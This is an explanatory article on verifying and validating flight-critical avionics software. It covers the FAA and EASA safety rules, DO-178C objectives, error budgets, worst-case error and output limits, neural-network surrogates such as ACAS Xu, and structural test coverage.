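# Bounding the maximum error and output of flight-critical software: verification and validation standards for conventional and learned components

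## The rules for airborne software and the terms they use

Flight-critical software is software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous condition of an aircraft. It moves the control surfaces of modern airliners, meters fuel to the engines, and calculates the speeds, altitudes and fuel quantities that pilots act on. Before an aircraft with such software can carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince an aviation authority that the software behaves acceptably in every condition the aircraft may meet. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

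The documents that govern this work differ in legal force. Regulations are binding, while circulars describe ways of complying that an authority has agreed in advance to accept, and a manufacturer may propose another. Committees of engineers write the industry standards, which matter to manufacturers mainly because the circulars refer to them.

### The safety rule for aircraft systems

The binding rule for large airliners in the US is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European certification specifications for large aeroplanes have a paragraph with the same number. The FAA rewrote the US rule in August 2024, and the new text does not contain the word "software". It requires equipment that affects safety to "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions" (Federal Register, 2024). Each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely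 improbable and must not result from a single failure. Each hazardous failure condition must be extremely remote, and each major one must be remote.

A failure happens to a part, such as a fuel probe breaking. A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft, such as the crew believing it has four tonnes of fuel when it has one, whatever the cause. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, assigns numbers to the probability terms. "Extremely improbable" means an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less, "extremely remote" means 10⁻⁷ or less, and "remote" means 10⁻⁵ or less. The average is the expected number of occurrences over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years,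 accumulates 90 million hours, so a condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the ceiling for catastrophic conditions, has roughly a 9% chance of ever occurring in the fleet.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident statistics. When regulators settled on it, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes were happening about once per million flight hours, and system failures accounted for about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gave a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition. The FAA applies this limit with some latitude, and a calculated value within a factor of three of it can still pass. The FAA regards a value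 that meets the limit as some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough, because the calculation is uncertain.

The ban on single failures also covers any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of one another, because the FAA counts such a set as a single failure. A second fuel probe protects against the first one breaking, but a second computer running the same program does not protect against a mistake in the program, because both computers will make the same mistake on the same input at the same moment.

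### Why software gets a level and not a probability

Hardware breaks at random, and engineers can measure how often. A program does not wear out, but it may contain a mistake, which takes effect every time an input reaches it. The FAA distinguishes errors from failures. It defines an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or a wrong action by crew or maintenance staff. Errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves.

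Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still accepts that for simple systems. Exhaustive testing is impractical for complex systems because there are too many possible inputs. A program that reads eight sensors, each with 4,096 possible readings, has 4,096⁸ (about 8 × 10²⁸) input combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years. The FAA lets manufacturers of such systems use development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more of this work the manufacturer must do.

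The amount of work for software depends on its design assurance level, a grade from A to E. Rapita Systems, a British maker of software verification tools, counts the objectives a developer must satisfy at each level and how many of them require "independence", meaning that someone other than the item's developer does the checking. The table lists those counts alongside the failure conditions and the FAA's ceilings.

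| Worst failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour, on the order of | Level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
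| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E | 0 | 0 |

Developing software to a level does not give it a failure rate, so a row of the table does not show that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. A safety analyst cannot put 10⁻⁹ for a program into a calculation the way one puts in a measured rate for a pump. Much of the difference between Levels A and B is in who does the checking and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. The increase from 69 to 71 objectives does not measure the difference in severity between hazardous and catastrophic failures.

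### The standards for systems and for software

The decision that a program is Level A is part of developing the whole aircraft, which is the subject of SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). SAE International is an engineering standards body, and ARP stands for Aerospace Recommended Practice. The European organisation EUROCAE publishes the same guidelines as ED-79B. SAE's companion volume, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), covers the safety analysis.

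The safety team lists what the aircraft must do, asks what would happen if each function were lost or malfunctioned, and classifies the result as a failure condition. The most severe condition sets the function's level. Each piece of hardware or software that carries out the function then gets its own level, which may be lower if the team can show that independent parts would have to go wrong together to cause the failure condition. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide from September 2026, notes that the detailed method for assigning levels moved from ARP4754 to ARP4761A in the 2023 revisions, so a manufacturer now needs both documents to justify a level.

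ARP4754B stops at the boundary of the software, and DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, applies from there. RTCA, an American standards organisation, issued DO-178C in December 2011, and EUROCAE publishes the identical text as ED-12C. The first version dates from the early 1980s. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, the 1992 version was a complete rewrite, and the 2011 committee was required to stay compatible with it. The committee put newer techniques in separate supplements, including DO-331 for model-based development and DO-333 for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. None of the supplements covers machine learning.

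The objectives concern the development process and its products. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists ten tables of them, from planning, through checks of requirements, design, code and tests, to liaison with the certification authority. No table gives a permitted error in kilograms or degrees. The objectives that touch on accuracy have the developer check algorithms and code, but the permitted error has to come from the requirements. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and observed that it rests on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. A program can therefore satisfy all 71 objectives and still be dangerous if its requirements set the wrong limit.

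The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), known as AC 20-115D, recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. A manufacturer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) takes the same position and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it case by case. This condition matters for learned components because they fit DO-178C badly.

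The FAA and EASA cite different revisions of the system-level standard. The FAA's circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous revision, ARP4754A. The FAA had not replaced the circular by September 2026, although Jama Software reports that the agency's 2026 lists of certification issues treat it as addressing the required aspects of the new revision, ARP4754B. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) names ED-79B as the currently recognised standard, but it is a memorandum and creates no legal obligation. In June 2026 SAE issued a clarification notice to ARP4754B, which also contains only recommendations. Anyone starting a programme would benefit from agreeing the revision with the authority before writing the plans.

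### Verification and validation: the fuel gauge

In the definitions that EASA takes from ED-79B, validation determines that the requirements for a product are correct and complete, and verification determines whether an implementation meets those requirements. Engineers outside aviation often use the two terms interchangeably.

An airliner's fuel gauge illustrates the difference between conventional and learned components. Probes at several points in each tank measure the height of the fuel, and other sensors measure its temperature and density. The navigation system supplies the aircraft's pitch and roll, which matter because fuel in a tilted tank collects at one end. A program estimates the fuel's mass from these readings. Conventionally, it uses a look-up table that stores the fuel volume for a grid of heights and attitudes, and interpolates between the stored values. A learned component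 could make the same estimate from the same inputs.

Suppose the fuel gauge must be within 200 kg of the true fuel mass whenever pitch is between 5° nose-down and 10° nose-up. To verify the gauge, engineers show by test, review or analysis that the program meets this requirement. To validate the requirement, they ask whether 200 kg is tight enough for the way crews plan their reserves, and whether the aircraft ever leaves that pitch range while somebody is relying on the gauge. Verification would not show that the gauge is accurate in a 15° nose-up climb, because the requirement does not cover that attitude.

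In August 2005 a Tuninter ATR 72 ran out of fuel and ditched off Sicily, killing 16 people, after mechanics fitted it with a fuel indicator meant for the smaller ATR 42. The indicator worked, but it converted readings for the ATR 42's tanks.

### Maximum output and maximum error

The fuel-gauge requirement has three ingredients: a component, something to compare it with, and a set of inputs. Write f for the component, so that f(x) is its output for an input x, where x is the whole list of sensor readings at one moment. Write g for the reference function, which gives the correct or trusted value for the same x. Write R for the input range, the full set of inputs for which somebody claims a guarantee. The maximum output is a pair of numbers, the largest and smallest values the component can produce:

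M⁺ = max f(x) and M⁻ = min f(x), over all x in R

The maximum error is the largest gap between component and reference:

E = max |f(x) − g(x)|, over all x in R

If a component has several outputs, each gets its own figures. If no input reaches the maximum, the figure is the smallest number that the outputs or errors never exceed.

American regulations already contain limits of this form. Section 25.1323 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, limits the error of an airspeed installation to 3% or 5 knots, whichever is greater. With flaps retracted, the limit applies "throughout the speed range" from the maximum operating speed down to 1.23 times the stall reference speed, and a similar range applies with landing flaps. The speed range corresponds to R, and the error limit would mean little without it.

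Whether the maximum error or the maximum output matters more depends on what the software does. The maximum output may matter more for a command to a control surface, because a large enough deflection can overload the structure even if the reasoning behind the command is sensible. For a fuel gauge, a bound on the output is nearly useless on its own, because a reading that always lies between zero and a full tank can still be wrong by a full tank.

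The reference g also needs care because it rarely equals the true value. Engineers usually compare a fuel gauge with a detailed geometric model of the tank, which has errors of its own. In the worst case the two errors add, so if the component stays within 150 kg of the model and the model stays within 40 kg of the real fuel mass, the gauge stays within 190 kg of the real mass. The 150 kg bound alone covers only the difference from the model.

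People who build statistical models usually report an average error, which can be small even when the maximum error is large enough to be fatal. A fuel gauge might be wrong by 10 kg over almost all of its input range but over-read by 3,000 kg in one thousandth of it, for example when the tanks are nearly empty and the nose is well down. Its average error over the range would be 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 3,000, or about 13 kg. Its root-mean-square error, which weights large mistakes more heavily, would still be only about 95 kg. An engineer who tested the gauge on 1,000 random inputs would have a 37% chance of missing the bad region.

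If that region shrinks to a millionth of the range, testing is even less likely to find it. The average error is then 10.003 kg, practically indistinguishable from 10 kg, and even 100,000 random tests miss the region nine times out of ten. Yet if the aircraft spends a millionth of its flying time there, on visits of an hour or less, the fleet encounters the error at least once per million flight hours, a thousand times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. The error also tends to occur near the destination, where low fuel and a nose-down descent often coincide.

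### Neural networks and the collision-avoidance tables

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of numbers, the weights, adds some constants, and passes the results through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With one such layer in the middle, the network is f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights and b₁ and b₂ the constants. A training program starts from random values for the weights and constants and adjusts them over many passes through a set of examples to reduce the error on those examples, nearly always the average error. After training, the engineers can freeze the network by storing its weights as constants. It is then a fixed function like any look-up table, and on the same hardware the same input gives the same output. M⁺, M⁻ and E are defined as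 before, but nothing in the training controlled them. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement, a gap that draft standards for machine learning are meant to fill.

The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA has developed. When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu chooses among five pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Instead of writing rules for this choice, its designers computed in advance the expected cost of each piece of advice for a very large grid of possible encounters, counting both the danger of collision and the nuisance of needless manoeuvres. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and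 the previous advice. In flight, the system looks up the five costs and picks the advice with the lowest cost.

The tables take up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each pairing of a previous advice with one of a few vertical time values, to reproduce the costs in a few megabytes. Each network is a surrogate model, a fast approximation used in place of a slower or larger trusted model.

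ACAS Xu has an advantage over the fuel gauge as a test case because its reference g is a finished table. An engineer can compute the exact error at every grid point, which leaves only the error between grid points to bound. But an error in a cost matters only if it changes the advice. Suppose every cost from the network lies within e of the cost in the table. If the lowest cost in the table is more than 2e below the next lowest, the network must pick the same advice as the table, because the lowest cost can come out at most e too high and the others at most e too low. If the margin is less than 2e, the error bound doesn't guarantee that the advice will be the same.

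## Setting the acceptable error and output

DO-178C leaves the permitted error to the requirements. Developers must check that those requirements are accurate, but the standard does not define accuracy. Holloway and Graydon had to assume that each project has an agreed definition from somewhere else, and they noted that without one, nobody can fully know what this objective means.

The design assurance level does not determine the acceptable error either. FAA's *AC 20-138D Change 2* (2016), a circular on navigation equipment, gives accuracy figures for equipment that uses barometric altitude to guide an aircraft down a descent path, and separately calls for software of at least Level C. The accuracy figure depends on what the aircraft is doing, while the level depends on the consequences of a malfunction, so a Level A program can have a looser tolerance than a Level D program.

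Where aircraft share airspace, regulators and international bodies set the limits, because an error in one aircraft can endanger others. Elsewhere the manufacturer sets most of them. For fuel gauges, section 25.1337 of the US rules fixes one point on the scale by requiring the gauge to read zero in level flight when only unusable fuel remains. The manufacturer's engineers would set the 200 kg tolerance in the fuel-gauge example by working out how large an error a crew could absorb without cutting into its fuel reserves.

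Some limits also come from the software developers. A programmer may cap an internal value to prevent overflow, although no system requirement mentions a cap. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developers must report it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a hazard.

### One limit, from the aircraft to the software

Between 29,000 and 41,000 ft, controllers may separate aircraft by only 1,000 ft vertically, so two aircraft with wrong altimeters could collide. eCFR's *Operations within airspace designated as Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum airspace* requires aircraft to meet minimum standards to fly there. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had set statistical requirements for how well the whole population of aircraft must keep its altitude. FAA's *AC 91-85B* (2019) explains how the FAA turned those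 requirements into limits for each aircraft type.

The limits apply to the altimetry system error, the difference between the displayed altitude and the true pressure altitude. For a group of aircraft of the same design, the FAA limits the average error to 80 ft at the flight condition where that average is largest, and the average plus three standard deviations to 200 ft at the condition where that sum is largest. The standard deviation measures how widely the individual aircraft spread around their average. The 80 ft figure appears in the regulation (CustomsMobile copy, August 2026).

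The 200 ft limit leaves room for other errors. The FAA also allows the autopilot to deviate up to 65 ft from its altitude in calm air, and the altitude selector to send a value up to 25 ft from the one the crew chose. If two aircraft one level apart have all three errors at their limits and toward each other, they are 1,000 − 2 × (200 + 65 + 25) = 420 ft apart. That distance must also allow for gusts and crew mistakes.

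An altimeter measures air pressure through static ports, small holes in the fuselage, but the moving aircraft disturbs the air around them. The resulting error varies with speed, weight and altitude. A program in the air data computer estimates this error and subtracts it. In the notation for maximum error, f is the correction the program applies, g is the actual error at the ports, and R is the range of speeds, weights and altitudes flown in this airspace.

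The FAA limits the total altimetry system error and leaves the manufacturer to divide it among the sources. The manufacturer must submit this division, called an error budget. EASA's *Altimetry System Error Components* breaks the error down in nearly the same way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a manufacturer budgets for the following errors at the worst flight condition. The program's correction differs from the flight-test reference by up to 30 ft, the reference may be off by 20 ft, and the pressure sensors have a common bias of 15 ft. If all three errors have the same sign, the group's average error is 65 ft, which is under the 80 ft limit. Individual aircraft vary around that average by 90 ft because of differences in the skin near the ports, 50 ft because of differences between ports, and 60 ft because of differences between computers, each at three standard deviations. These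 variations are independent, so they combine to √(90² + 50² + 60²) = 119 ft. The total is 184 ft, which is under the 200 ft limit.

The software requirement is that, for every speed, weight and altitude in R, the correction must lie within 30 ft of the flight-test reference. At 35,000 ft, 30 ft of altitude corresponds to a pressure difference of about 0.34 hPa, or one part in 700 of the static pressure.

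Every aircraft in the group runs the same program, so at a given speed and weight they all have the same approximation error. The FAA therefore treats that error as fixed for the group and includes it in the average. In the budget above, one more foot of software error adds a full foot to the total, while one more foot of variation between ports adds only about 0.4 ft. If a neural network replaced the stored correction, its maximum error would replace the 30 ft entry and be added in full. The manufacturer would also have to revise the budget, because the FAA considers a revised budget necessary to properly evaluate a change to these components.

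### Adding up an error budget

Whether the fuel gauge meets its 200 kg limit depends on the rule for adding its errors. Suppose the tanks hold 20 tonnes, making the limit 1% of capacity. The height probes contribute an error of 0.5%, the density sensor 0.3%, and the program that converts heights into mass 0.4%.

Adding the three gives the worst case:

0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2%, or 240 kg

The root sum of squares gives a smaller figure:

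√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.50 = 0.71%, or 141 kg

The gauge passes by the root sum of squares and fails by the worst-case sum.

The root sum of squares works because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent random quantities add. It is justified when the errors vary from one occasion or one aircraft to another, when they are independent, and when each figure has the same statistical meaning, such as three standard deviations. Any constant part of an error has to be removed first and added separately. Under FAA guidance for altimetry, engineers add the average errors with their signs, take the root sum of squares of the variable parts, and add the two results. The FAA warns them to include only independent errors in the root sum of squares.

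The gauge's error can also exceed 0.71%. If each contribution is three standard deviations of a normal distribution, the gauge is wrong by more than 141 kg about one time in 370, and by more than 200 kg about one time in 45,000. If the three figures are instead hard limits and each error is equally likely to fall anywhere within its limit, the gauge is wrong by more than 141 kg about one time in 12, and by more than 200 kg about one time in 180. The 0.71% figure is therefore incomplete unless the engineer also states which case applies.

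The worst-case sum is justified when a guarantee must hold every time. It is also the safe choice when errors may share a cause, such as cold fuel affecting both the probes and the density sensor, or when there are no data on how the errors are distributed. The FAA uses it for an aircraft that seeks altimetry approval individually, with no group of sister aircraft from which to measure variation. For such an aircraft, the remaining static-port error plus the worst combination of electronics tolerances must stay within 160 ft in the conditions where it flies most, and within 200 ft in the rest of its operating range.

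Adding worst-case errors becomes more pessimistic as the number of contributions grows. Ten equal and independent errors add up to ten times a single error, but their root sum of squares is only about 3.2 times a single error. An engineer who always adds worst cases may require sensors that nobody can build, or report an error that an aircraft is very unlikely to show.

A program's error fits the random model badly, because it is fixed for given readings and an aircraft can sit at an unfavourable combination of fuel level and pitch for an hour of cruise. The careful course is to treat the probe and density errors as random and add the program's maximum error in full:

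√(0.5² + 0.3²) + 0.4 = 0.98%, or 197 kg

The gauge now passes with 3 kg to spare, and the software requirement is a maximum error of 0.4%, or 80 kg. The tank model accounts for 40 kg of that, so the program can add at most 40 kg of error.

### Absolute limits and limits with a probability

Some requirements forbid a value outright, and others limit how often an aircraft may exceed it. The table compares limits for navigation and altitude keeping. RNP stands for required navigation performance, and the number after it is a distance in nautical miles. The satellite figures come from ICAO's Annex 10 and apply to one class of approach with vertical guidance.

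| Function | Limit | How often it may be exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Route navigation, RNP 1 | 1 nautical mile from the intended track | 5% of flight time |
| Route navigation, RNP 1 | 2 nautical miles from the intended track | Probability of 10⁻⁵; above this the pilot must get an alert |
| Satellite approach | 16 m horizontally, 20 m vertically | 5% of the time |
| Satellite approach | 40 m horizontally, 50 m vertically | Without a warning in 10 seconds, 2 in 10 million approaches |
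| Altimetry, aircraft approved singly | 160 ft in the usual conditions, 200 ft in the rest | Never |
| Autopilot altitude hold | 65 ft from the acquired altitude | Never, in straight and level flight in calm air |

The 95% figure for navigation allows an aircraft to spend three minutes of every hour outside the limit. The figure describes the whole population of aircraft on the route, according to the FAA's *Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, a section of its manual for pilots. RNAV 1, an older kind of specification, has only this figure. RNP 1 adds the alert, which is what protects an aircraft on a neighbouring route.

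A system that meets the 95% accuracy limit can still exceed the outer limit too often. If the distance from track followed a normal distribution with exactly 95% of values inside 1 nautical mile, it would exceed 2 nautical miles with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, nine times the threshold for an alert. Reducing that probability to 10⁻⁵ would require 95% of values to lie inside 0.89 nautical miles. Real navigation errors may reach extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts, so a good 95% result is weak evidence that a system meets the outer limit.

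For navigation, the FAA's *AC 90-105A* defines total system error as the vector sum of path-definition error (the difference between the defined path and the desired one), position error (the difference between the estimated position and the true one), and steering error (the deviation from the defined path). The FAA treats path-definition error as zero because operators check their navigation databases. If the steering error stays within 0.5 nautical miles 95% of the time and is independent of the position error, the 1-nautical-mile limit of RNP 1 leaves √(1² − 0.5²) = 0.87 nautical miles for the position error. On the final approach, where the total limit is 0.3 nautical miles, the steering error must be much smaller.

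A satellite receiver cannot measure its own error, because it has no true position to compare against. It computes a protection level, a distance that its error should exceed only with a specified, very small probability, given the satellites in view. When the protection level is larger than the alert limit of 40 or 50 m, the receiver warns the crew, even if its position is accurate to a metre. The requirement therefore covers both the position and the bound on its error. A receiver that reports too small a bound is dangerous even when its average accuracy is excellent.

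Absolute limits apply only under certain conditions. The altitude-hold limit does not apply in turbulence. Under the FAA's navigation circular, equipment for barometric descent guidance has five seconds after a manoeuvre to return to its stated accuracy. A manufacturer can also reduce the range over which a limit applies. For older aircraft types, altimetry limits rise to 120 ft for the average error and 245 ft for the average plus three standard deviations in conditions where the aircraft fly less often. If an aircraft type exceeds those limits, the manufacturer may bar it from that part of the range and record the restriction in the flight manual.

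The 200 ft altimetry limit for a group of aircraft combines both kinds of limit, because it must hold at the worst flight condition but applies statistically across the group. If errors at that condition are normally distributed with a mean of 80 ft and a standard deviation of 40 ft, about one aircraft in 740 will have an error above 200 ft. The FAA does not ask manufacturers to find such aircraft by calibrating every one in flight, because it considers that unduly onerous, but anyone who does identify one should have it corrected.

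The evidence needed depends on the kind of limit. To show that a program meets an absolute limit, an engineer needs the input range and a bound that holds everywhere in it. For a probabilistic limit, the engineer also needs to know how often inputs from each part of the range occur in flight, because an error that is acceptable at a rare input may violate the limit at a common one.

### Limits on output: authority and rate

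When a program moves something, safety engineers usually limit its commands. An authority limit sets the largest movement the program may command, and a rate limit sets the maximum speed of that movement. Section 25.1329 of the US rules forbids an autopilot to produce hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, in normal operation or after a malfunction. This assumes that the pilot starts to correct within a reasonable time. The rule contains no figure in degrees, so the manufacturer has to derive one.

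Suppose a fault drives a control surface steadily in one direction. With an authority limit A and a rate limit r, the deflection after t seconds is at most the smaller of A and r × t. If A is 3°, r is 0.5° per second and the pilot needs three seconds to notice and take over, the surface moves at most 1.5° before then. Engineers calculate the loads and the change of flight path for 1.5°, and also for the full 3° in case the pilot is slower. If any of the results is unacceptable, they lower r or A.

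Designers cannot lower the limits indefinitely, because the function must still be able to perform its task. If damping a strong gust takes 2° of movement at 0.4° per second, the limits must be above those values. If the highest safe limits are below what the function needs, the design has to change.

The acceptable deflection also depends on speed. Aerodynamic force grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so 8° at 150 knots produces about the same force as 2° at 300 knots. Designers therefore often vary the authority limit with airspeed, but the limit then depends on the airspeed reading. If the reading is stuck at 150 knots while the aircraft flies at 300, the program may command 8° and produce four times the intended force without exceeding the limit set for 150 knots.

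The wording of a limit can matter as much as its value. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS function moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the air. Boeing first limited this movement to 0.6°, then raised the limit to 2.5°, at 0.27° per second. The limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots trimmed the nose back up, so a faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, it activated more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and allows only one activation for each event.

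### Why a wrong value is usually worse than none

An undetected altimeter error is more dangerous than a blank display, because the crew can see that a display is blank and use the other altimeter. An altimeter that reads 500 ft too high with no sign of a fault gives the wrong altitude to every system that depends on it. The autopilot holds the wrong altitude, and the altitude alerter gives no warning because the displayed altitude matches the selected one. The transponder sends the same wrong altitude to the ground, so the aircraft appears to the controller to be where it should be.

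The FAA requires the manufacturer to show by analysis that undetected altimetry failures occur no more than once per 100,000 flight hours. A failure counts towards this rate only if it pushes the error outside its limits and a comparison between the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit would not reveal it.

FAA guidance for navigation equipment classifies loss of navigation separately from misleading information, which is a wrong position given without an alert. On precise satellite approaches (LPV and GLS), losing guidance is typically a major failure condition and misleading guidance is a hazardous one. The limits for those classes are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so loss may occur a hundred times as often as misleading guidance. In cruise both are major, although loss can drop to minor if the aircraft has another suitable means of navigation. Misleading information stays major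 because a second system helps only if the crew has a reason to check it.

A software requirement that limits error only when the output is valid does not specify what the program should do when a reading is out of range or a sensor stops responding. A complete requirement also states when the program must declare its output invalid, how quickly it must do so, and how often it may do so without cause. A program that declares its output invalid too readily will meet its accuracy limit but fail its limit on loss of function.

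Some functions cannot safely stop producing output. In a fly-by-wire airliner, where computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, losing the commands from all of those computers could be as catastrophic as a wrong command. Engineers therefore cannot reduce errors in such functions by accepting more outages. The output must always be present and within its authority, so designers often pair a complex controller with a simpler one that can take over in flight.

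## Showing that conventional software stays within its limits

The fuel-gauge program may add at most 40 kg to the error of the tank model. To show that it stays within that limit, its developers follow the chain of products that DO-178C defines. They write high-level requirements for what the program must do and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Other engineers check each product against the one before it by review, analysis or test. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reports that this verification accounted for about 70% of Airbus's avionics software development costs in 2018.

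### The objectives on accuracy and range

Reviewers check that each requirement is accurate and unambiguous and that no two conflict. A requirement to "stay within 40 kg" would fail this review because it specifies neither the reference nor the range of pitch, roll and fuel level over which the limit applies.

Reviewers also check the algorithm, the planned method of calculation, for accuracy and for its behaviour near discontinuities, where a tiny change of input makes the output jump. Delmas, Goubault and colleagues, in *Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software*, published an arctangent routine that resembles those in Airbus's control software and has such a jump. For x between 0 and 1 it uses

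arctan(x) ≈ x(15 + 4x²) / (15 + 9x²)

and for x above 1 it subtracts the formula's value at 1/x from π/2. At x = 1 the routine returns 0.7917, while the correct value is 0.7854. Just above 1 it returns 1.5708 − 0.7917 = 0.7791. The output therefore drops by 0.0125 radians, or about 0.7°, at a point where the true arctangent is rising.

Delmas and colleagues published the routine to demonstrate a rounding analysis, and they proved that its rounding error never exceeds 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. They also concluded that the routine does not amplify errors in its input, but they analysed the ranges below and above 1 separately, so their analysis did not detect the jump between them. The algorithm's reviewers are responsible for finding it.

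At Levels A, B and C, reviewers then check the accuracy and consistency of the source code. Paragraph 6.3.4.f of DO-178C lists what they should look at, and several of the items can push an output outside its limits:

- Overflow happens when a result is too large for the space that holds it.
- Resolution is the smallest step a stored number can take. Code that stores fuel mass in multiples of 50 kg cannot stay within 20 kg of the true value.
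- Floating-point numbers keep a fixed count of significant digits, so almost every operation rounds its result.
- Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take. If a flight-control program must finish every 10 milliseconds and once takes 12, a correct command arrives late.
- The stack is the memory where a program keeps temporary values. If it outgrows its space it overwrites other data, and the outputs may be wrong with no sign of a fault.

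The committee added floating-point arithmetic to the list only in 2011 (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). The 2011 text also states that reviews and analyses alone may not be enough to check timing and stack use, so developers may need tests as well.

The requirements and the code must also suit the target computer that will fly, especially its response times and its input and output hardware. For example, if fuel probes measure heights up to 2,000 mm in a tank with a floor area of 12.5 m², and the computer converts each reading into an 8-bit number, one step is 7.8 mm, or about 78 kg of fuel. No code on this computer could meet a requirement to show every change of 20 kg. A 12-bit converter would reduce the step to about 5 kg.

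Floating-point results can also differ between builds of the same source code, because they depend on choices the compiler makes. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2007) gives examples. A proof about the source code therefore needs a further argument that it holds for the executable code.

### Tests inside and outside the range

Testers derive each test from a requirement and work out the expected result in advance. For normal-range tests, they divide the valid inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test a typical value from each class and the values at its boundaries. For the gauge, whose pitch range is 5° nose-down to 10° nose-up, they would test both ends and some angles in between. They run time-dependent functions, such as filters that smooth a noisy signal, for many steps in succession because the output depends on earlier inputs.

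Robustness tests use abnormal inputs. For the gauge, these might be a pitch of 10.1° or 40°, a probe that stops responding, or the special floating-point value that marks an invalid result. A requirement must specify the expected response, such as declaring the output invalid. Pothon reports that the committee added a clarification because some developers had misread the earlier version of the standard and treated robustness tests as extras outside the requirements. If no requirement covers an unresponsive probe, however, developers won't test for one.

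DO-178C does not fix the number of tests. For a program with eight inputs, testers need 17 tests if they start from typical values and move one input at a time to its minimum and maximum. Testing every combination of minimum, typical and maximum values takes 6,561 tests. The smaller set misses any error that appears only when two inputs are extreme together.

For a small enough function, a developer can propose exhaustive testing instead, which the FAA's comparison of the two versions lists as an alternative method. A function of two 12-bit readings has 16.8 million possible inputs, and a computer that runs a million tests per second can test them all in 17 seconds. The largest output and largest error in that run are the true maxima because the run covers every possible input.

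### What coverage measures

Requirements coverage analysis checks that every requirement has tests, and structural coverage analysis measures how much of the code those tests exercised. The structural coverage required depends on the design assurance level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

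Suppose the gauge turns on a warning when its data are valid and either the fuel is low or there is a leak. Four tests achieve MC/DC for this decision, valid AND (low OR leak).

| Test | Valid | Low | Leak | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "valid", tests 1 and 3 only in "low", and tests 3 and 4 only in "leak". The warning changes within each pair, so each condition independently affects it. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the Level B criterion, but both would still pass if a programmer had inverted the leak signal. Test 3 would fail, because the warning would be on when it should be off. For a decision with n independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

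Developers may count only requirements-based tests toward code coverage. If those tests leave a line of code unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. Writing a test just to reach the line would hide the cause. At Level A, developers must also verify any code the compiler adds that cannot be traced to a source statement.

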